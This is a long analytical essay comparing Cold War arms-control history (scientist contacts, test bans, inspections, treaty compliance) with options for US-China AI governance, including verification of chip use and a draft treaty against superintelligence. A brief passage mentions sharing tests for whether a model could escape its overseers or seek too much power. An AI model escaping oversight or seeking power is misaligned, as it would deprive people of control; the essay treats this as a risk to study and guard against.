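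The monitoring project shows the difference between the two systems. It went from a conversation in Copenhagen to working seismometers in Kazakhstan in nine months. In Washington, the idea of a test halt was easy to introduce. A congressional staff member had attended the Moscow workshop, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same. But the Senate was not ready to agree, the Reagan and Bush administrations resisted, and an American halt did not become law until October 1992.

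A leader who can adopt a policy alone can also drop it alone. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after an 18-month halt that the United States had not joined. Nikita Khrushchev had also announced a halt, in March 1958, and resumed testing in 1961, although the United States and Britain had joined later in 1958. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the collapse of that halt partly to doubts about verification and to domestic pressure to test again. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union had exploded the largest bomb ever built. Laws are harder to undo, though they take longer to make, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992.

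Evangelista found that after 1989, when Soviet political life opened up, activists and scientists could campaign freely and be heard more easily, but they had less success in getting policies carried out. Their earlier success had depended on the leader's power to impose a decision. Now more people had a say, and the leader could no longer impose a decision on all of them.

The networks were not enough by themselves. Evangelista compared several issues under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev, with and without scientists' networks and with and without a receptive leadership. He concludes that outsiders were at times crucial because they gave a closed society information and ideas that favoured moderate responses over hard-line ones. Pugwash met throughout Brezhnev's 18 years in power, yet those years produced no Soviet test halt like Khrushchev's or Gorbachev's. Contact seems to have kept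 ideas and friendships available until a leader wanted them. The benefits therefore come slowly and at an uncertain time, but outsiders who wait for such a leader before making contact will not already know someone like Velikhov.

### Economic strain and American pressure

Gorbachev might have changed course without the scientists' influence, because the Soviet economy was stagnating and the armed forces consumed a large share of its output. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev and his allies promoted ideas about security that suited his economic programme, which needed less costly military policies and calmer relations with the West. On this view, the scientists supplied a justification for what he already wanted.

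Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) found that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few basic accounts of the policy changes that economic decline made necessary. They warn that ideas may look more important than they were because more people studied them.

Another rival explanation is that Reagan deserves the credit. The strongest version is that his military spending and SDI confronted the Soviet Union with an arms race it could not afford, and Gorbachev gave in. Abrams (2001) dismisses this as a conservative myth in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, but it deserves a fairer test.

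The three explanations can be compared by looking at particular decisions. Economic strain accounts well for Gorbachev's wish to avoid a Soviet SDI, but he needed scientists to assure him that the cheap choice was also safe. American critics helped provide that assurance, though Velikhov might have reached the same conclusion without them, since he was an expert on high-power lasers and had led his own critical review of Soviet proposals in 1983. If SDI was meant to draw the Soviet Union into ruinous spending, the scientists' advice helped it avoid that spending.

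Economic strain explains the test halt less well, since nuclear tests were a small part of military spending, and it does not explain why Gorbachev let in foreign monitors. American pressure does not explain the halt, because the United States kept testing and did not ask him to stop. A wish for good publicity probably played a part. The monitors are the clearest case of outsiders making something possible, because nobody would have believed a Soviet team's report that there had been no Soviet tests. But Gorbachev had stopped testing almost a year before they arrived. They made him willing to be more open, and they may have affected Congress at least as much as Moscow.

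Gorbachev made his largest concession in 1987, when he stopped insisting that the United States accept limits on SDI before he would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons. That February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the two issues, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, argued in public that SDI would fail on its own. In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. Supporters of pressure can fairly point out that Gorbachev conceded while Reagan held firm. Yet von Hippel notes that Congress, influenced by Garwin and other critics, had by then confined SDI to research. Gorbachev conceded when the threat looked smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of SDI made him do it.

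Gorbachev probably wanted to end the arms race mostly because of the economy. Contact between scientists helps explain which measures he chose, how quickly he took them and why Americans believed him. The participants may exaggerate their role, and Evangelista relied partly on interviews with them, but he also used party archives. Even a modest effect on decisions this important would have been worth far more than the workshops and seismometers cost.

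### China and the test ban

China came to arms control late, and in 1980 it joined the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms treaties, with very few specialists in the subject. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston traced how a community of specialists formed in the Foreign Ministry, the armed forces and the weapons institutes. Chinese diplomats had to respond to technical proposals, so the government copied other countries by creating groups of experts to help them. These experts then began attending Pugwash and similar meetings.

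Johnston separates three ways that taking part in such talks can affect a state. Its officials may copy other states' routines because they are new and unsure what to do. They may seek approval and avoid embarrassment. They may also change their beliefs. He uses China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 as a hard case, because the treaty seemed to harm China's military position. China had tested far less than the United States or Russia, so a ban would freeze its disadvantage. Nobody offered China a large reward for signing, and the aid Japan had frozen in protest at Chinese tests was small.

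Johnston concluded that China's leaders acted mainly out of concern for the country's standing. They did not want to be seen blocking a treaty that most of the world supported, including the developing countries China claimed as friends. This supports the contact view only in part, because it means that involvement in arms control changed what China's government did, but not necessarily what its leaders believed about nuclear tests. In an article earlier in 1996, Johnston had judged that China's arms-control policy until then showed more tactical adjustment than real learning.

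Later evidence suggests that China gave up less by signing than it seemed to. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls a talk in Beijing in 1994, when he was director of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Du Xiangwan, a senior Chinese weapons scientist who knew several leading Americans through Pugwash, was certain that China would sign, but only after a few more tests. That October, while Hecker was visiting China's main weapons institute, his hosts set off a nuclear device in the western desert without his knowledge. China's seven tests between 1992 and 1996 gave it lighter, smaller and safer warheads, according to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard that Hecker draws on, so China had much of what it wanted by the time it stopped testing.

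But the treaty did limit China. China ended with 45 or 46 tests, compared with 1,054 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union, and Hecker thinks it will struggle to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it had tested by 1996. China has never ratified the treaty. American officials have accused it of carrying out very small tests since then, but von Hippel and colleagues consider the seismic evidence ambiguous. The treaty has not limited how many warheads China builds.

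Contact may also have made the ban easier for China's weapons scientists to accept. They told Hecker that they planned to maintain their warheads without testing, much as the Americans did, using computer models and laboratory experiments. Scientists who know how to do this have less reason to fight a ban. The Chinese scientists seemed to Hecker to accept the end of testing more readily than American or Russian weapons scientists did.

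### Help that needs no treaty

Sometimes a state gains from making its rival's weapons safer, since a missile launched by a Russian officer without orders could kill Americans. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech at a conference in Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear about it. American experts also discussed such controls with Soviet colleagues. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though outsiders don't know how much the American hints influenced them.

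China asked for the same help but did not get it. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site. Hecker reports that Agnew's hosts asked for American help with weapon locks and that Agnew took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have got such help from Russia.

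In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that governments share this kind of technology with some rivals but not others partly because of how complex it is. A government can explain a simple safety idea in a speech without revealing how its own weapons work. A complex system takes practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, so specialists have to work side by side, and each side risks exposing its secrets. Governments will seldom allow this unless their scientists already know and trust one another. Early locks were simple enough to describe from a distance, but later ones were built deep into the warhead. By the time China wanted help with them, the United States would have had to reveal much more, to people it knew much less well.

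American scientists did get that close to Russia's nuclear complex. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, guards and weapons scientists went unpaid while thousands of warheads sat in four new countries. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to spend defence money on the problem. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. It also helped remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Hecker and other laboratory directors worked directly with their Russian counterparts to track bomb materials and lock them up.

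In a private conversation at a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, soon to be Russia's minister of atomic energy, that Russia dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Von Hippel and colleagues report that under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, between 1993 and 2013. The deal earned Russia roughly $17 billion and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power plants.

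Some of these cuts would have happened without American help, because arms treaties required them and Russia could not afford to keep the weapons. The money and the scientists made the process faster and probably much safer. But the work depended on Russia's poverty and on good relations. By 2012 Russia was richer and resented American access to its sites, and that year it announced that it would not renew the programme's main agreement. A narrower one replaced it in 2013. At the end of 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia stopped most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material at its own sites. The inspections and conversations ended, but this did not reverse the earlier dismantling of warheads.

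Technical work with China was smaller, and American politics did at least as much as Chinese politics to stop it. By 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories to learn how to measure and track nuclear material, and Hecker says their group laid the foundation of China's system for doing so. In 1999 a congressional committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. China later offered to resume it if the United States stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and benefited both sides. The Bush administration was willing to call the work legal but not beneficial, so the laboratories never resumed their programme.

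Civilian institutes were able to continue. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Americans and Chinese improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work on nuclear terrorism and related dangers that Stanford University ran with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. Contact at this level continues even though official cooperation has stalled. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports a meeting on nuclear security near Beijing in July 2026.

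### Improving AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks a binding agreement probably isn't achievable for now. Each country could still make its own systems safer, whatever the other does, because it fears the consequences for itself. He calls this "AI safety in parallel". Officials could use the new dialogue between the two governments to warn each other about emerging threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial talks.

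Sheehan's test for sharing something is whether it adds far more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he says, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. American laboratories have worked longer on technical safety, while Chinese regulators have more experience of registering and testing models, so the two countries can learn from each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of weapon locks and points out that engagement between experts can make later cooperation possible, as Ding's argument also implies.

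The proposal does not require either side to believe the other's promises. Sheehan argues that a serious conversation about a particular risk soon reveals whether the other side has thought about it and started to build protections. An American official can learn from this what the Chinese understand, though not what they will do. Without such information, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win. Sheehan also rejects trading looser American chip controls for Chinese action on safety, because a government that acts only to win a concession will do the work half-heartedly.

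The comparison with weapon locks is weak because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, while safety work in AI often does both. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way of making AI follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots far more useful and profitable. The proposal works best for precautions that each side would want even without a rival. If a precaution would slow a company down by six months, knowing that the other country understands the danger does not remove the fear of falling behind. Learning that the other country has done very little about the danger could even make the race worse. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough if the technology develops in a more dangerous direction.

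### What contact can leak

The main objection is that scientists who meet to discuss safety will also teach each other how to build more dangerous things. American critics of contact with China have made this argument since the Cox Report, and it had some basis. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the US intelligence community in 1999 and concluded that China had obtained classified information about American warheads, including the W88, the most modern submarine-launched type, and that this had probably sped up some Chinese work. But the panel blamed espionage and advised the government not to abandon scientific contacts, which could help with safety and non-proliferation.

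Hecker defends the exchanges, but he gives what may be a better reason to worry about them than the Cox committee did. He thinks China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, checked computer models against experiments and tied research to weapons. Chinese scientists learned this from visits and from years spent at American universities, and China then rebuilt its weapons institute as a modern scientific laboratory on the American model. A list of forbidden subjects would not have stopped them from learning this. But most of it was visible in any good American physics department, and students and returning researchers probably brought home much more of it than a few delegations did.

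Information leaked in both directions. Agnew brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site so that Los Alamos could work out how the ground there carried seismic waves. Three of the five Americans who toured China's weapons sites in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker writes that when the visits stopped, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme.

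Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have tried to work out which conversations about AI are safe. Their *Topics for Track IIs* separates two dangers. Participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and they may reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. The paper finds many subjects where both dangers are small. Experts can discuss how companies assess risks before releasing a model, what has worked in national regulation, how an AI catastrophe might come about, and which uses of AI every country should forbid. They can also discuss some technical work, such as how to spot when a system is behaving abnormally or keep it from seeking too much power.

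Sharing tests is more difficult. IAPS is open to experts sharing the technical details of tests for whether a model could escape its overseers. Sheehan would also like the two countries to exchange methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens. A good test of that kind may show which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, which a weapons programme would want to know. Sheehan recognises that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and suggests discussing general approaches if the details seem too risky. RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and talk about managing risk and reporting incidents. That would reveal less sensitive information, but it would also leave out some of the knowledge most likely to prevent an accident.

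In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) describe two other ways such meetings can backfire. The first is that an argument that AI could destroy humanity also implies that AI will be extremely powerful, so a listener may conclude that his own country must build it first. They report that they and their colleagues have repeatedly seen this reaction, and they advise organisers to keep military uses of AI off the agenda because these encourage participants to think about winning. The second is that participants can lose influence at home if others see them as too friendly with an adversary, as happened to some members of Pugwash. Inviting people from several countries can make a meeting look less like a private deal between rivals, but it would do little for a Russian physicist whose government treats foreign contact as a sign of treason.

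Leakage also has to be weighed against what Chinese developers already get from published research, open-weight models, distillation and espionage. A workshop that keeps to the subjects on the IAPS list adds very little to this. The risk grows when companies send engineers who know how their newest models work, because an engineer can give away a useful method in a casual answer. Guest and colleagues recommend both setting rules against sharing technical specifics and choosing people who will follow them. This will mean losing some of the people who know most about the systems.

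## The view that verified bargains work

Even when American and Chinese officials agree about the dangers of AI, each government may refuse to slow its companies down for fear of being the only one that does. People who favour verified bargains think an agreement can remove that fear if each government can check what the other is doing and gains more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. The two sides need not trust each other or share any values. The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological rivals, yet by 1991 they had destroyed every missile the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required them to destroy.

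Bargains are attractive for dealing with non-liberal states because they need only a leader who wants something the other side can give. Even a ruler who cares only about his own power gains when a rival accepts a limit on its weapons. Persuasion needs a leader who is willing to listen, which the Soviet Union lacked for the 18 years Brezhnev led it.

### Restraint and racing as a game

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain a dangerous AI programme or race ahead with it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

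| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, but a state that restrains alone gets nothing, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing while the rival restrains is worth 3, and racing when both race is worth 2, then the best choice depends on p, the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is greater than two thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60% will race, although it would prefer that nobody did. Reassurance that raises its estimate to 70% will lead it to hold back.

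If racing against a restrained rival were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage, racing would be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would then be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 5 is more than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance fails and only a change in the payoffs can make restraint the better choice.

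Verification can change these payoffs. Suppose there is a chance d that a restrained state catches its rival racing early enough to race too, so that both end up with 2. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d, which is less than 4 once d is greater than one third. The restrained state also does better, getting 2d on average instead of 0. With an even chance of detection, restraint is again the better choice when p, the chance that the rival shows restraint, is above two thirds. With a 90% chance of detection, p only has to be above about 11%, so better verification reduces how much each state needs to trust the other.

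Payoffs also change when leaders learn more about the danger. If a leader thinks racing alone carries more than a one in five chance of catastrophe, and values a catastrophe at 0, its expected payoff drops from 5 to below 4. The scientists' meetings described earlier could help a bargain in this way, even if they never produced one.

Nobody can measure the real payoffs, and a government that expects to win a race may see no reason to talk. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce one. It says they do not seem open to a deal on nuclear weapons.

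### Why inspection can be dangerous

If checking for cheating were enough, states would often agree to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a puzzle, because arming cost the world about $2.7 trillion in 2016 and rivals could save much of that by cutting back together. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain it, since a government could always prove that it was keeping its word by letting the other side look everywhere. They argue that inspections are themselves a security risk, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

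In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, cheating costs k and has a chance λ of producing the new weapon. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability τ. The agreement deters cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapon than if it were punished, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left-hand side is the largest reward the other state could offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that cheating would forfeit it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. For any given temptation, τ must reach some minimum to make cheating a bad idea.

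Monitoring is safe only up to a certain level. The more the inspectors see, the better their own state would do in a conflict, and beyond some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed that safe level. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

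Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Hussein had good reason to do this, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

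Democracies have made the same calculation. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies to see. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

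The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can verify compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The final treaty let each side watch the gates of one missile factory. A sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

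Coe and Vaynman expect agreements with closed states to be harder to reach. Newspapers, satellites and spies reveal less about these states, so an agreement needs more inspection, and each inspection could expose more secrets, including evidence of corruption or of quarrels within the army. China has a further reason for caution because it has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States, so it depends more on keeping its missiles' locations secret.

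A neutral inspectorate could help, if both sides believed that it would report violations and keep everything else secret. Better sensors can also make inspectors unnecessary. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count launchers from space. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by the New Books Network, that a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

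The theory probably does not explain every failure. Officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can always say that it would expose secrets. The model also assumes that a state that gives up weapons gets a better settlement of the underlying dispute. Beijing's most dangerous dispute with Washington is over Taiwan, and it is hard to see what the United States could offer there. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, objects more generally that hostile governments will not limit the weapons they consider critical to their political goals, and that Western academics who design treaties assume otherwise.

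### How states could check an agreement on AI

Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working for months. The supply of these chips is easy to watch, at least outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Most proposals therefore start with a record of every chip, and inspectors would follow each one from the factory to its data centre. China's own chipmakers would have to admit inspectors too.

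*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that owners declare chips already in use, and that inspectors visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could begin this now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, although it takes many people and cannot be continuous.

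Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. In one method, the operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both governments trust to see whether the results match. If the logged jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were running, too little time is left to train a forbidden model.

A rough calculation shows how accurate inspections would have to be. The strictest proposal would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A run of that size takes one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, about 280,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A cheat who spread the forbidden run over a year would use only 0.3% of them, and inspectors would have to account for the other 99.7%. If the limit were a hundred times higher, the cheat would need about a third of the year's chip-hours, which is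 much harder to disguise. A higher limit is easier to check, but it allows more dangerous models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking that could back one another up:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features in the chip that record its work | The inspecting state may not trust whoever made the chip |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
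| Power meters and similar sensors, with reruns of declared jobs | Technical problems remain, and the reruns need a trusted data centre |
| Whistleblowers | Everyone who knows may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence agencies | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

They think any one of these could be enough if states developed it fully. States will probably be able to evade the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three could start sooner but are likely to work less well in China and Russia. For example, an engineer in Shanghai who told foreigners about a secret data centre could be charged with espionage.

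The conflict between transparency and security applies here too. One data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, customers' private records and work for the armed forces. Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the cables between chips instead of reading the data, so inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. For example, inspectors would let 128 chips exchange data freely with one another but give the group only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest of the building. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not work efficiently with other groups to train a large model.

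Undeclared chips are probably the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding them is the first part of any scheme to fail as dangerous models need less computing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15%. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site just below that size could do the forbidden run of 10^24 operations in little more than a day. Intelligence agencies could certainly find more than Epoch AI did from public sources, but a treaty this strict would depend heavily on spies and defectors.

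### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of an agreement, with commentary. The agreement would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers knew how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

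| Subject | Rule | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above 10^24 operations; American and Chinese inspectors must approve any above 10^22 | No new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 |
| Chips | Groups with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) go into declared, monitored sites within 120 days | Military and intelligence data centres count too, though with gentler checks |
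| Research | No work on much better training methods, more efficient AI chips or better ways of making them | An end to China's effort to catch up in chipmaking |
| Suspicious sites | Inspectors get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | Foreign teams could enter sites that China had never declared |
| People | Interviews with researchers, auditors in some laboratories, and asylum for whistleblowers | Chinese citizens could lawfully report their own government to foreigners |

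The last row may be the hardest for the Communist Party to accept. China treats foreign-funded groups as a police matter, and this treaty would forbid it from punishing a citizen who gave foreign officials evidence of a secret state project.

China would gain a lot in return. The United States would give up its lead. At first, only the two countries would sit on the council that runs the treaty, and either could veto its decisions. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, which would reverse much of current American policy. Sales of chipmaking machines, however, would need both countries' consent. A government that expected to lose the race might find these terms tempting. Russia would have no seat at first and would have to accept rules written by its two larger rivals.

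The ban on research is included because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, and its makers would not need permission. Research is much harder to watch than chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them. They admit that a small group working on a completely different approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

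Another weakness of the plan is that inspecting a suspicious site requires the whole council's agreement, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look bad, and the other side could respond by leaving the treaty. But a state that was cheating would still have gained time, which matters most if AI is advancing quickly.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and the treaty goes far beyond anything in the US-China talks on AI in 2026. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building and adding limits later. The case for verified bargains does not depend on this treaty. Two governments could agree, for example, that every frontier model must be tested for whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction before a company releases it widely. Baker and colleagues point out that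 much of the checking would be the same, since inspectors would still need to know which model they were testing, but China would give up much less than under the treaty.

### The record of compliance

All this effort is wasted if China and Russia break the agreements they sign. The best evidence that they will is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention with the United States and Britain that banned such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

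In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but learned how large it was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect anything, and a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon.

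The dispute over the INF Treaty is less one-sided. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had made the tests look legal by firing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and over short distances from a mobile one. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also complained that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could fire banned missiles.

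NATO backed the American account, which is probably right. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, from a launcher in the same family as those in Romania. The test made the Russian complaint look less far-fetched, though it did not show that the launchers in Romania had violated the treaty.

China's clearest test came from a gas. CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol all countries were to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. These are the estimates from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2021), in thousands of tonnes a year:

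| Period | Eastern China | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 | 56 |
| 2014–2017 | 15 | 70 |
| 2019 | 5 | 52 |

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China roughly doubled and then fell by two thirds. That fall accounts for about 60% of the worldwide decline, though the share could be from 30% to 90%. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the scientists' findings with causing a Chinese crackdown. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say more cautiously that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government "perhaps" prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

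The caution is sensible. Emissions of two gases connected with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so some factories had probably stopped by 2017, before the scientists announced anything. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* that old foam leaks more gas than earlier studies assumed, so illegal production was smaller than it seemed. In 2018 Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 firms, found ten small ones using CFC-11, and seized only 29.9 tonnes of it. But leaking foam would not explain why emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, rose and fell in the same region.

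Even if exposure did cause the crackdown, the case is weaker evidence about China than it looks, because the culprits seem to have been private firms trying to save money, and the Chinese state gained almost nothing from their cheating. It suggests that Beijing will police its own companies when foreigners can prove a violation, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if the secret project were its own. The improvement does seem to have lasted for at least one related gas. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) finds that China has phased out CFC-12.

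The United States has more often left agreements openly. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. It left the Iran deal although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with it. Russia then left Open Skies too. In 2023 it left a treaty on conventional forces in Europe and suspended its part in New START, three years before New START ended. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the INF, Open Skies and conventional forces treaties with making relations between East and West more stable and predictable.

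Withdrawing from an agreement with notice is more honest than cheating and gives the other side time to react, but the possibility of withdrawal still makes the agreement worth less. A Chinese official considering the draft treaty on superintelligence would have to ask whether the next American president would keep to it after China had let foreigners map all its data centres.

### Regime type or ease of detection

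The Soviet Union is the most useful comparison, because its system of government stayed much the same while the ease of detecting violations varied. In 1972 it agreed to limits on missile launchers, which American satellites could count, and it largely kept to them. In the same year it signed the biological weapons convention, which nobody could check, and broke it on an enormous scale. Ease of detection, not regime type, explains this difference, though part of it may come from the terms, since the launcher limits allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States had.

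Russia later behaved in a similar way under a single treaty. In September 2017 international inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Inspectors who can verify the destruction of thousands of tonnes still have little chance of finding a few grams.

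Democracies have cheated in secret too. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force or tanks, but in the 1920s the democratic Weimar Republic secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union and later tank crews at another Soviet base. In December 1926 a British newspaper revealed the two countries' military cooperation, a Social Democrat denounced it in the German parliament, and the government fell. A Soviet newspaper could not have exposed Biopreparat, and no member of the Soviet parliament would have dared to condemn it. Regime type therefore matters partly because it affects how easily anyone can discover cheating, although exposure did not stop the training in Germany's case.

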